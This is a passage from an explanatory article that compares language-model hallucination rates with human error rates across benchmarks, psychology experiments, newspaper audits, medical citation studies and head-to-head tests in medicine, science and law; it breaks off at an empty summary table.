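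Hallucination rates on tests like this are much lower than on HalluHard, mainly because the model is given the whole source. It does not have to recall facts, find a document or keep track of which of several pages supports which sentence. It can also avoid errors by staying close to the article's wording. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article still passes, because the test measures only grounding, meaning whether the source supports the statement.

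The scoring may also hide some errors, because HHEM gives one score to the whole summary, and a long summary with one wrong detail could still score above 0.5. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that detectors of this kind, including HHEM, perform poorly on summaries in which people had marked the hallucinations. It presents an alternative, FaithJudge, which shows a general language model several human-annotated summaries of the same article before the model judges a new one. FaithJudge's verdicts agree with human ones much more closely than those of the other detectors.

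*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested leading hallucination detectors on answers that models had based on retrieved documents, and found that the detectors still had ample room for improvement. A language model with simple marking instructions did about as well as the specialized detectors.

### Sampling what people really ask

HalluHard uses deliberately difficult questions, and few people use chatbots mainly to summarize articles they have already found. Measuring an everyday error rate would require a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed and each claim checked against the web. The chatbots' developers hold those conversations. Many everyday questions are easy, so the same model should have a much lower error rate on such a sample than on HalluHard.

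Low rates of bad claims are harder to measure. Suppose a marker wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims and misses 20% of bad ones. If half of all claims are bad, the marker will reject 42.5%, which is a usable estimate. If only 2% are bad, it will reject 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and most of the claims it rejects will be sound.

A marker's overall agreement with people does not reveal this problem. When only 2% of claims are wrong, a marker that accepts everything agrees with a perfect human checker 98% of the time but finds no errors. A developer that publishes an error rate from real traffic should therefore also publish how often its marker rejects correct claims and how often it accepts wrong ones.

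Developers also have an interest in the result. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises this concern about FACTS, a set of factuality tests that Google built and its own model topped. Google took precautions, such as keeping some questions private and accepting models from other companies. Outsiders would find it harder to repeat a test that uses real conversations, because the developer can't simply publish what its users wrote.

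### One generation of models, very different rates

The GPT-5 models' results depend heavily on the choice of test. All the figures below come from Fan and colleagues, who took the LongFact and SimpleQA results from earlier work. LongFact is an older test of long answers.

| Test | Model | Search | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-5 family | No | A claim that the marker can't support | About 1% at best |
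| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking | Yes | A short answer that isn't correct | 4.9% |
| HalluHard | GPT-5-thinking | No | A claim whose citation is wrong or doesn't support it; in programming, any answer with an invented element | 64.8% |

LongFact's questions are about subjects that are well documented on the web, and its usual marker checks claims against search results, accepting support from any source. HalluHard's questions are often about obscure material, and answers must also cite the exact source. A true statement with the wrong citation would therefore pass on LongFact but fail on HalluHard. None of these figures measures GPT-5's error rate in general.

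HalluHard's results without search can't sensibly be compared with human performance. Most lawyers, for example, would say they needed to look up cases and page numbers rather than try to cite them from memory. HalluHard does not count such a reply as a hallucination, but its instructions require citations, which makes models more likely to supply them.

Of these tests, SimpleQA with search comes closest to comparing a model with a person who has a search engine. GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1%, almost the same as the 94.4% in OpenAI's human check, in which people could also look things up. The test favoured people in one respect, since OpenAI had kept only questions where two people agreed on the answer. The results modestly support Amodei's claim, because a model with search was about as accurate as a person with search on short questions with findable answers. Neither figure separates wrong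 answers from abstentions, so they do not show whether the model or the people made more false statements.

HalluHard with search could provide a more demanding comparison, because lawyers and researchers do similar work, but Fan and colleagues did not give the questions to people. A fair version would give the legal questions to lawyers and the programming questions to programmers, set a time limit, and mark their answers as strictly as the models', including page numbers. The postgraduates who tested the marker spent around ten hours on about 120 claims. A lawyer with that much time would probably beat Opus 4.5's 33% easily, but might not with only five minutes per answer.

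## How often people get facts wrong

Psychologists, journalism researchers and medical editors were counting human errors long before people were compared with chatbots. They checked words recalled from a list, claims to have heard of something, newspaper stories and footnoted statements. The error rates they found range from about 8% to about 60%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted.

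### Words that were not on the list

People who study a list containing "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sew" often also remember "needle", which was not on the list. The psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott made this effect famous in 1995 using 24 lists of 15 words, each built around a common word that they had left out. People frequently recalled the missing word, or recognized it when they saw it later. According to Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011), the rate of false recall stays high even when experimenters urge people not to guess.

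How often people falsely remember a word depends heavily on the word list they are given. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested the original 24 lists and 12 newer ones. The most effective lists led at least 60% of participants to remember a word they had not seen. Others caused this error much less often, although the researchers had designed every list to produce it.

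Sincere false memories like these are probably the closest human counterpart to hallucination. But the 60% figure is the share of people who recalled the one missing word that each list was designed to suggest, so it isn't the error rate of human memory. If someone recalls nine of the 15 words correctly and adds the missing word six times out of ten, about 6% of the words they report are wrong on average (0.6 out of 9.6).

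The experimenters also chose lists that cause errors, much as OpenAI's question writers chose SimpleQA questions that its models failed. The experiments prove that people sincerely remember things that did not happen, but they can't show how often people do this outside the laboratory.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

In a test of overclaiming, people rate how well they know various things, some of which the researchers made up. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues gave such a test to 137 psychology students at a Canadian university (*The Over-Claiming Technique*, 2003). The students rated 150 items, including historical names, books, scientific terms and consumer products, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Thirty of the items were made up but plausible.

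On average, the students claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. That comes to about 53 real items and 7.5 invented ones per student, so about 12% of the things they claimed to know did not exist. If half of the items had been invented, the same behavior would have raised that share to about 36%. Similarly, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model answers depends on which questions it is asked.

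The 25% rate counts ratings as low as 1 out of 6 as claims. A student who vaguely thinks a name sounds familiar has not confidently stated a falsehood, and a stricter cutoff would give a lower rate. The ratings also aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to work out how often students who felt certain were wrong.

To separate what the students knew from how readily they claimed to know it, Paulhus and colleagues used signal detection analysis. Its two standard formulas use the share of real items claimed (H) and the share of invented items claimed (F):

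- Accuracy: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Reluctance to claim: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. For the average rates of 44% and 25%, d′ is about 0.52 and c is about 0.41. A person who could not tell real items from invented ones would have a d′ of 0. A positive c means the person leans towards saying "never heard of it". The students claimed to recognize a quarter of the invented items even though they were, on the whole, reluctant to claim knowledge.

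Students' ability to tell real items from invented ones was only weakly related to how many items they claimed to know. Students with higher IQ scores were better at telling the two apart, while more narcissistic students claimed to know more items of both kinds. Similarly, larger models knew more on AA-Omniscience but did not consistently hallucinate less.

Instructions also affected how much people overclaimed. In a second experiment, Paulhus and colleagues warned some of 239 students that certain items did not exist, and those who noticed the warning overclaimed less. In a third, 76 students answered once honestly and once to make as good an impression as possible. They overclaimed more when trying to impress, although they all knew that the test contained invented items. People would probably claim to know fewer than 25% of the invented items if they were told to admit ignorance when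 unsure, as models are on AA-Omniscience.

### Errors in newspapers

Scott Maier of the University of Oregon, a former reporter, and his colleague Philip Meyer ran the largest audit of American newspapers. They sent 4,800 local stories from 14 newspapers to sources for those stories and asked them to mark any errors. They received 3,287 replies, a 68% response rate. American Journalism Review reports that the research took place in 2002 and 2003, though the audit is often dated to 2005, when the results came out.

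Stray quotes Maier's central finding that sources found errors in more than 60% of the stories. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that the total, 61%, includes both factual errors, such as a wrong name, number or quotation, and what the researchers call subjective errors, meaning something correct but misleading. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports the two types separately. Sources found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories and a subjective error in 46.5%.

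The press has sometimes confused the two. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) wrongly reported that 61% of the stories contained factual inaccuracies.

The 48% figure is the better one to compare with hallucination. The most common subjective complaint, in 28% of stories, was that essential information was missing, and an omission is not a false statement. The factual errors are closer to hallucinations, though not all of them would count. Sources said that the paper had misquoted someone in 21% of stories, written a wrong headline in 15% and got a number wrong in 13%. They also reported misspellings in 10%, which hardly anyone would call hallucinations. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), the sources gave the factual errors an average of 2.8.

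Sources with a complaint had more reason to fill in the six-page questionnaire, so the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. If none of the people who didn't reply had found a factual error, the rate would fall to 33% of all 4,800 stories. If all of them had, it would rise to about 65%. The true figure is probably well inside that range.

The sources can spot misquotations that an outside fact-checker could not, but they may also call an unwelcome statement an error. Tillinghast found in 1982 that reporters often insisted the disputed stories were accurate, and concluded that much of the perceived error was a difference of opinion. A small Irish study, which Porlezza and colleagues describe, offers some evidence that errors are common even when sources aren't the judges. Its researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found at least one error in 29 of them (54%).

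Porlezza and colleagues repeated the American audit in Europe in 2008. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of 504 stories, but rated them as slightly less serious than American sources had. The Italian figure was 52%, with a response rate of only 15%. Mitchell Charnley used the same method in the United States in 1936 and found errors in 46% of stories.

All of these rates measure the share of stories that contain an error, not the share of claims that are wrong. If a story contains 30 factual statements and errors are independent, a 2.2% error rate per statement would put at least one error in 48% of stories. The 30 is a guess, and newspaper errors probably cluster, but journalists could get the great majority of their facts right even if half of their stories contain an error.

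### The kinds of mistake that newspapers correct

Newspapers don't correct most of their errors, so published corrections are not a reliable shortcut for counting them. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* describes research in which sources spotted 2,615 factual errors, and no newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles. Of 130 sources who asked Maier's newspapers for a correction, only four saw one published.

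Corrections are more useful for learning what kinds of mistakes people make. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classified 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023.

| Type of error | Corrections | Example (printed, then correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a person, place or organization | 57 | Washington State, Oregon State |
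| Phrase | 30 | "imposed sanctions on Deloitte", "criticized KPMG" |
| Number with the right number of digits | 29 | 30 million yen, 35 million yen |
| Date | 24 | June 2020, June 2021 |
| Wrong characters with the right sound | 23 | The surname Honda, written two ways |
| Word with a similar meaning | 18 | Sales, operating profit |
| Number with too many or too few digits | 15 | 2 tons, 20,000 tons |
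| Word with the opposite meaning | 14 | Youth employment, youth unemployment |
| Unit or period | 11 | Per barrel, per gallon |
| Other word | 9 | "proposed" a budget, "expected to propose" one |
| Grammar | 4 | "11th 1st", November 1st |

Many of these errors are slips by people who knew the right answer or had it in their notes. A Japanese writer types the sound of a word and then selects the characters, and can easily pick the wrong ones for a surname. Dropping the character that means "ten thousand" turns 20,000 tons into 2 tons.

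Iwamoto and colleagues looked for the same types of error in two collections of false answers attributed to language models. Only one of the 620 answers they examined involved wrong characters, a wrong number of digits or a wrong unit, compared with 49 of the 234 human corrections (21%). The models typically erred by substituting one thing for another of the same kind, such as one former Japanese prime minister for another.

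The contrast may be less sharp than it appears from these numbers. One collection, HaluEval, dates from 2023 and contains answers that its makers deliberately induced models to get wrong. The other consists of answers to questions, while the Nikkei corrections concern reported news. People also confuse names. Such mistakes were the largest category in the corrections, at 24%, so much of what newspapers correct does look like a model's error.

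The corrections give no error rate, because nobody counted the errors that Nikkei did not correct or the statements it got right. A language model could in principle search the archive for the uncorrected errors. Iwamoto and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 147 of the corrected errors, without giving it access to outside sources. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged words that were errors, was 16.9%. GPT-5.4 was too inaccurate to estimate the error rate this way, though newer models with search might do better.

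### Misreported sources in medical papers

Medical researchers have produced the most relevant human figure for tests such as HalluHard, which check whether a cited source supports a claim. They distinguish citation errors, such as a misspelled author's name or a wrong page number, from quotation errors, in which a paper misrepresents what its source says. A "quotation" here is any statement with a reference attached, even if it doesn't repeat the source's words.

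Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, gives examples of major and minor citation errors. In one major error, a paper cited an article by Lowe as evidence that alcohol increases the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the article was about treatment and did not mention causes. In another, a paper said that its patients' blood lead levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure, and cited a study of rats in which kidney failure had persisted after lead levels returned to normal. An example of a minor error is writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

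The measured rate of quotation errors depends on the denominator. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and found a total error rate of 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%. But most of those studies divided the number of errors by the number of references checked, and papers often cite the same reference more than once. If 100 references are cited for 156 statements and 25 of the statements are wrong, the error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per statement.

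Mogull recalculated the quotation error rate per statement for 15 studies and got 14.5%. About two-thirds of those errors were major. Baethge and Jergas adopted the same approach in their 2025 update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, which covers 46 studies and 32,074 quotations. It found a total error rate of 16.9% and a major error rate of 8.0%. Applying the new method to their original 28 studies lowered the total error rate from 25.4% to 17.0%. The older figure still circulates, as in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, which quotes researchers who say that about one in four references contains errors.

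The 16.9% may be too low. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the studies, which had an average error rate of 12.7%, while the other 24 averaged 21.5%. Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The rate does not appear to have fallen since the 1980s, and it was only slightly lower in more prestigious journals.

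Nearly all of these errors are certainly human, since the quotations date from 1984 to 2022 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. A similar study of current papers would be harder to interpret, because some errors would come from chatbots the authors used.

When Claude Opus 4.5 answered HalluHard's research questions with web search, about 24% of its claims that had a sound reference went beyond what the source supported. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.2-thinking was 48%. The 16.9% rate for medical authors suggests that they misreport their sources less often than either model, though Opus 4.5's rate is well within the range that individual studies of people have found. The comparison is rough because HalluHard's questions are deliberately hard and its marker also rejects true claims that are only partly supported, while the medical authors had months to write, chose what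 to cite and went through peer review.

If 8% of quotations contain a major error and errors are independent, a paper with 30 quotations has a 92% chance of containing at least one major error. The chance is lower if errors cluster. Baethge and Jergas had planned to report how many papers contain an error, but too few of the original studies reported this.

### What carries over to a comparison with models

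The figures for professionals describe trained writers who work with editors or reviewers and risk embarrassment if they get something wrong. An ordinary person, who has neither the training nor the editors, would presumably make more errors writing a local news story or a medical paper, so these rates don't represent the "humans" in Amodei's sentence.

These writers also chose subjects they knew. A court reporter asked about cardiology would give far fewer correct answers, but might not give many more false ones, because most people asked about an unfamiliar drug say they don't know. People's error rate on subjects they know therefore can't predict their error rate on a general test, whether the test counts errors per question or per answer.

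Laboratory experiments that use word lists or invented items expose people to traps they rarely meet in daily life, and neither kind samples what people normally say. So the overclaiming results do not mean that people invent a quarter of what they say they know.

Human error is best measured where there is a written text and someone able to check it. The best data are on medical quotations, where researchers have checked tens of thousands of statements and the denominator allows a cautious comparison with models. Newspaper stories are also well covered, but the largest audit is more than 20 years old and its results are per story. There seems to be no usable figure for ordinary conversation, and the data on Amodei's own examples are little better. Porlezza and colleagues mention that researchers have applied Charnley's method to television newscasts, but politicians are harder to measure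 because fact-checkers tend to pick statements that look doubtful.

Capable people often get things wrong, as Amodei assumes in his argument about intelligence. But his comparison of models with humans requires an error rate, and nobody has one for people in general. Testers check a model's long answers by splitting them into claims and checking each one. Researchers could record volunteers for a week and do the same with what they say, but many of the claims would be about things they couldn't check, such as what a colleague said at lunch or when the bus came.

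## Studies that give people and models the same task

Error rates from separate studies allow only rough comparisons between people and models, because the questions and marking differ. In a fairer test, both do the same task and the same experts mark the results. Most such studies are in medicine, with a few in science and law. People have usually made fewer errors when summarizing a record in front of them. Models have tended to do better when the task involves searching a large body of material or thinking of everything a good answer should include.

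### Summaries of a hospital stay

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares summaries by doctors with summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for 100 randomly selected stays at the University of California, San Francisco. The doctors had written theirs during ordinary work between 2019 and 2022. The model wrote its summaries from the notes staff had made during each stay. Two hospital doctors checked each summary against those notes, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it.

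The model made 60% more errors, but an error could be something left out as well as something wrong.

| Errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Omissions, which are not hallucinations, account for about four-fifths of the gap. The model averaged 1.16 inaccuracies and hallucinations per summary and the doctors averaged 0.96, so the model made about 21% more false or unsupported statements. The doctors hallucinated slightly more than the model, though the difference could be due to chance.

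Some of the statements counted as doctors' hallucinations may have been true. A doctor who treated the patient could have learned something that nobody wrote down, and the reviewers had only the notes to check against. The model had no information beyond the notes, so anything it added to them was invented.

The reviewers also rated the errors' potential harm from 0 to 7. Individual errors averaged 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the doctors. But the model's summaries as a whole scored 0.84, against 0.36 for the doctors', probably because the model's contained more errors. Both scores are very low, and the reviewers had no clear preference for either set.

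A larger study in the Netherlands used GPT-4o, a somewhat newer OpenAI model. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 hospital departments. Two clinicians scored both summaries in each pair from 1 to 5 without knowing which one a doctor had written. The median correctness score was 5 for both the model and the doctors. The model's summaries were more concise but less complete.

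When at least half of the scores are at the top of the scale, small differences in correctness are hard to see. Mehri and colleagues also asked the clinicians whether they would trust each summary for routine use. At least one of the two had doubts about 4.5% of the doctors' summaries and 14.7% of the model's. Those doubts could have come from omissions as well as false statements, so these figures aren't hallucination rates. The model's figure may also be slightly too low, because the researchers excluded six cases in which it failed to produce a summary.

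### Notes written from a recording

An AI scribe is a program that drafts a doctor's notes from the audio of an appointment. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) tested a scribe made by Suki, a company involved in the study, on 97 recorded visits in five specialties. In each specialty, one doctor who had not been at the visits wrote notes from the recordings and transcripts, and the scribe worked from the same material. Two clinicians assessed both notes for each visit without knowing which one the scribe had written.

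Hallucinations appeared in 20% of the doctors' notes and 31% of the AI scribe's. The doctors had never met these patients, so their hallucinations can't be explained by things they already knew about the patients, as those in the discharge summaries might be. Their rate is high for specialists who could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

The scribe's disadvantage may be smaller than it looks, because its notes were more thorough and less succinct, and longer notes have more room for errors. If errors are independent, the scribe's notes would need about 66% more statements than the doctors' for the error rates per statement to be equal. It is unclear whether they were that much longer. Only five doctors wrote the human notes, so one unusually careful or careless doctor could have shifted the human result noticeably.

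Despite the hallucinations, the reviewers preferred the scribe's note in 47% of assessments and the doctor's in 39%. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* made a much smaller comparison, of 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic. The clinicians' notes scored 4.83 out of 5 for accuracy and the AI's scored 4.67, but the AI's were clearly more thorough. In both studies, the AI notes recorded more of the conversation and were slightly less accurate.

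### Advice on difficult cases

Models did better in a test of medical advice that penalizes omissions heavily. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since expanded), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built 100 cases from questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, specialists rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Advice can fail by including a harmful action or omitting a necessary one.

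In one NOHARM case, a cancer patient had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with precautions. That advice is dangerous but need not contain a false statement, so NOHARM measures something broader than hallucination.

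The main score combines two measures:

- Precision (P) = the share of recommended actions that specialists judged appropriate
- Recall (R) = the share of appropriate actions that the answer included
- Combined score (F1) = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The calculation weights actions by the harm at stake, with a severe harm counting 24 times as much as a mild one. It also penalizes omissions. Suppose 95% of a doctor's recommendations are appropriate, but they cover only half of what the patient needs. The doctor would score 66%. A model whose recommendations are 80% appropriate and cover 75% of what the patient needs would score 77%, even though its share of inappropriate recommendations is four times the doctor's.

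In April 2026, 101 doctors in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine each wrote plans for six of these cases. For two cases they could use web search and medical references but no AI. For two more they had GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use anything they liked. Software built on Google's Gemini models marked the doctors' plans and the models' plans in the same way. Its marks matched those of human doctors about as closely as the doctors' marks matched each other.

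The doctors did better with AI than without it, but still scored below many models working alone. Wu and colleagues also found that the doctors often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. If the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4, so the doctors knew some things that the model had missed.

These results do not show that doctors give harmful advice more often than models. Wu and colleagues report that the models' advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, but they compare the doctors with the models on the combined score. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

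The test may also favour models in two ways. Eight language models proposed the actions on the list, so a sensible step that only a doctor would think of could be missing and earn no credit. The marking software also often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Doctors used to writing brief notes for colleagues would probably lose more points this way than a chatbot, although the instructions asked both doctors and models for a complete answer.

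### Summaries of medical research

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared expert and AI summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The expert summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes new studies for doctors, and the AI summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee then checked how often each set of summaries stated its conclusions broadly.

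A conclusion counted as broad if it applied to a whole group without saying how many or which members, if it put a result in the present tense, or if it recommended an action. Another part of the study used abstracts. One reported that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which goes well beyond that result. In one of the milder cases, which few readers would call a hallucination, an abstract said that drinking coffee "did not" cause significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not".

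The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share.

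Compared with the experts' summaries, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers accessed it directly, 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times as high for DeepSeek. Claude, made by Amodei's company Anthropic, was not part of this comparison. But in the tests on abstracts, none of the three Claude versions differed significantly from the original texts, which suggests that Claude might have done better against the experts. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, so the prompt doesn't seem to explain the problem.

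The tendency may have persisted in later models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping statements such as "this treatment helps patients" for reporting science, while the people surveyed clearly disfavoured them.

Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the conclusions were broader than those in the original text, not whether they were true. An overgeneralized statement may still be true, so overgeneralization is better described as a failure of grounding than as a subtle form of hallucination, as they call it. The human summarizers were specialists writing for other specialists. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might do worse.

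The result appears to conflict with that of Van Veen and colleagues (2024), who found summaries from their best adapted models more complete and correct than those of medical experts. But their models summarized short clinical texts, such as radiology reports and patients' questions. A discharge summary draws on notes by many people over several days, and a research article is many pages long, so a model has more opportunities to lose a detail or a qualification when summarizing either.

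### Searching the scientific literature

The clearest results in the models' favour come from FutureHouse, a research organization. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe PaperQA2, a system that uses language models to search for papers, pick out relevant passages and write an answer based on them. It can search again if the first search finds too little.

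The LitQA2 test has 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and every question includes the option that there is not enough information to answer. The human participants had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had about a week and could use any online tool.

| LitQA2 | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Declined | Wrong, share of given answers |
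|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66% | about 12% | 22% | 15% |
| People | 68% | about 24% | about 8% | 26% |

The paper reports the shares of right answers and, for PaperQA2, of declined questions. The other shares are calculated from these. People and PaperQA2 got almost the same number right, but people gave about twice as many wrong answers. PaperQA2 has the lower error rate whether one counts all questions or only those answered, so this result supports Amodei's claim either way.

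The difference lies mainly in which questions each side chose to answer. For every 100 questions, PaperQA2 gave about 14 fewer answers than the people did, with about 12 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones. This is evidence that a model can judge when to abstain at least as well as trained scientists can.

The people had less reason to abstain, though. Skarlinski and colleagues paid them between $3 and $12 per question, depending on performance, and asked them to answer as many questions correctly as possible. Unless wrong answers cost them money, it made sense to guess, especially on a multiple-choice test. People who lost money for each wrong answer would probably have declined to answer more often.

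In a second test, the researchers used a version of PaperQA2, called WikiCrow, to write encyclopedia articles about human genes. They compared 240 of these articles with the Wikipedia articles on the same genes. Experts graded 375 statements from the two sets without knowing where each came from. They found that 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Another 3.5% of WikiCrow's statements had no citation, compared with 13.6% of Wikipedia's.

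Some of these statements were probably true and only cited the wrong source. Skarlinski and colleagues sorted the errors themselves and found that 12 WikiCrow statements and 26 Wikipedia statements contradicted their sources, overstated them or had no support in any of them. These errors, the closest to hallucinations, make up about 7% of the WikiCrow statements that the experts graded as valid items and about 15% of Wikipedia's.

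Wikipedia may be a low standard for comparison, however. The cited source failed to support 29% of the cited statements in Wikipedia and 14% of those in WikiCrow. Baethge and Jergas's figure for published medical papers, 16.9%, is much closer to WikiCrow's. The volunteers who wrote Wikipedia's gene articles also weren't taking part in a test, and they may have added to an article years apart. A paid biologist with a deadline might well have written better articles.

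FutureHouse built both the system and the tests, which is a reason for caution. To guard against tuning the system to the questions, it wrote 101 of them after most of the engineering was complete, and PaperQA2's accuracy on those was not significantly different from its accuracy on the earlier ones. The advantage also comes from the whole system rather than the language model alone. Skarlinski and colleagues expected GPT-4 to still hallucinate if asked to write such articles on its own.

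### Legal research

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, gave 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three specialized products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers supplied by a US firm provided the human results without using generative AI, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) defines an accurate answer as one that is substantively correct and has no incorrect elements.

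Alexi reported in a press release that, by that standard, its product scored 80% and the lawyers 71%. If these are shares of answers, about 20% of Alexi's answers and 29% of the lawyers' fell short. Alexi responded to 99% of the questions, so few of its failures can have been unanswered questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of each other, so the specialized tools had little advantage over ChatGPT.

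The figures come from a company with something to sell, and the sample of products probably makes AI look better than it is. Artificial Lawyer notes that key companies did not take part, and that at least one major vendor took part but then kept its results private, which a company with a poor score has the most reason to do. Even so, ChatGPT is a general product that millions of people use, and its result doesn't depend on which legal vendors took part and released their results.

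### What decides who makes fewer errors

The age of the models probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the 2024 version of Suki's scribe are all old now, and all did worse than doctors, but PaperQA2 was built on models of the same generation. GPT-4 Turbo made 60% more errors than the doctors in San Francisco, yet it was also the most accurate of the models that FutureHouse tried for picking out and summarizing passages. The same model can therefore contribute to a worse result than people's in one task and a better one in another.

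Newer models don't always outperform people, either. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked human experts and a frontier model to write code for a data analysis. The experts did better on average, and their results varied less. Variation matters because a model with a respectable average can still occasionally make a very large mistake, which a count of errors would not show.

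Elsewhere, people and models perform about equally well. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models rated the strength of the evidence in papers on microbes and cancer, and most of their ratings were within one level of the experts' consensus. Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly too generous and GPT-5 slightly too strict. When asked about a study's methods, the models also tended to list the same points as one another, far more than raters in the other groups did. If models also miss the same errors, asking a second model will catch fewer of them than asking a second person.

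Counting omissions as errors makes the models look worse in the discharge summaries, where they left out twice as much as the doctors. In NOHARM it probably makes the doctors look worse, because a short plan that contains only good advice still loses points for everything it doesn't mention. Counting only false statements, which are what Amodei's claim is about, would change both results.

Time and tools don't explain well why people made fewer errors than the model in one study and more in the other. The biologists had a week and full internet access for LitQA2, yet gave more wrong answers than PaperQA2. The doctors in San Francisco wrote their summaries during busy working days and still made fewer errors than the model. More time might have helped both groups, but it can't be the main reason their results differed.

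The task itself explains more. A doctor summarizing one patient's stay has a limited set of notes and knows what matters in them, so a model's wide reading helps little. A biologist looking for one finding among thousands of papers can easily settle on the wrong one, so software that reads 14 or 15 papers per question has an advantage. Models have some of their lowest error rates when they summarize a supplied text, as in Vectara's and similar tests, but professionals seem to have even lower ones.

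How familiar people are with the subject probably matters too. The summarizers at NEJM Journal Watch were writing about their own fields, whereas the doctors in NOHARM were generalists answering questions that their colleagues had found hard enough to send to a specialist. Specialists would presumably have scored higher, but no study has yet compared models with them on those cases. There are too few studies to separate the effect of familiarity from that of the task.

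### Old models and ordinary questions

Most of these results are for models that developers have since replaced several times. The most current is the 2026 update of NOHARM, which includes tests up to June 2026 but is older than GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models. Models' scores on AA-Omniscience rose steeply within ten months, while human error rates seem to change slowly.

Findings that a 2024 model beat people therefore probably still hold, but findings that people did better may be out of date. The scribe's rate of 31% may have fallen below the doctors' 20% by now, though nobody has shown that it has. Palm and colleagues called their notes from October 2024 somewhat outdated. But error rates don't always fall, and most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested overgeneralized more than the older ones.

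None of these studies covers open factual conversation, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. The people were doctors, lawyers, scientists and Wikipedia editors doing skilled written work. Most had sources in front of them, and all had time to reconsider what they wrote. Ordinary people talking from memory would probably make more errors, so a model that makes more errors than a cardiologist in a discharge summary could still hallucinate less than the average person in conversation.

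LitQA2 matches his claim most closely, because its questions have definite answers, it counts abstentions separately, and it gives both people and models access to sources. But it is two years old and asks about obscure biology. A more direct test would put everyday questions to a random sample of adults and to current chatbots, and would be cheap compared with the medical trials.

The table lists the main comparisons. The last two columns give error rates, except where they say otherwise.

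| Study | Task | Model or system | What the figures measure | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
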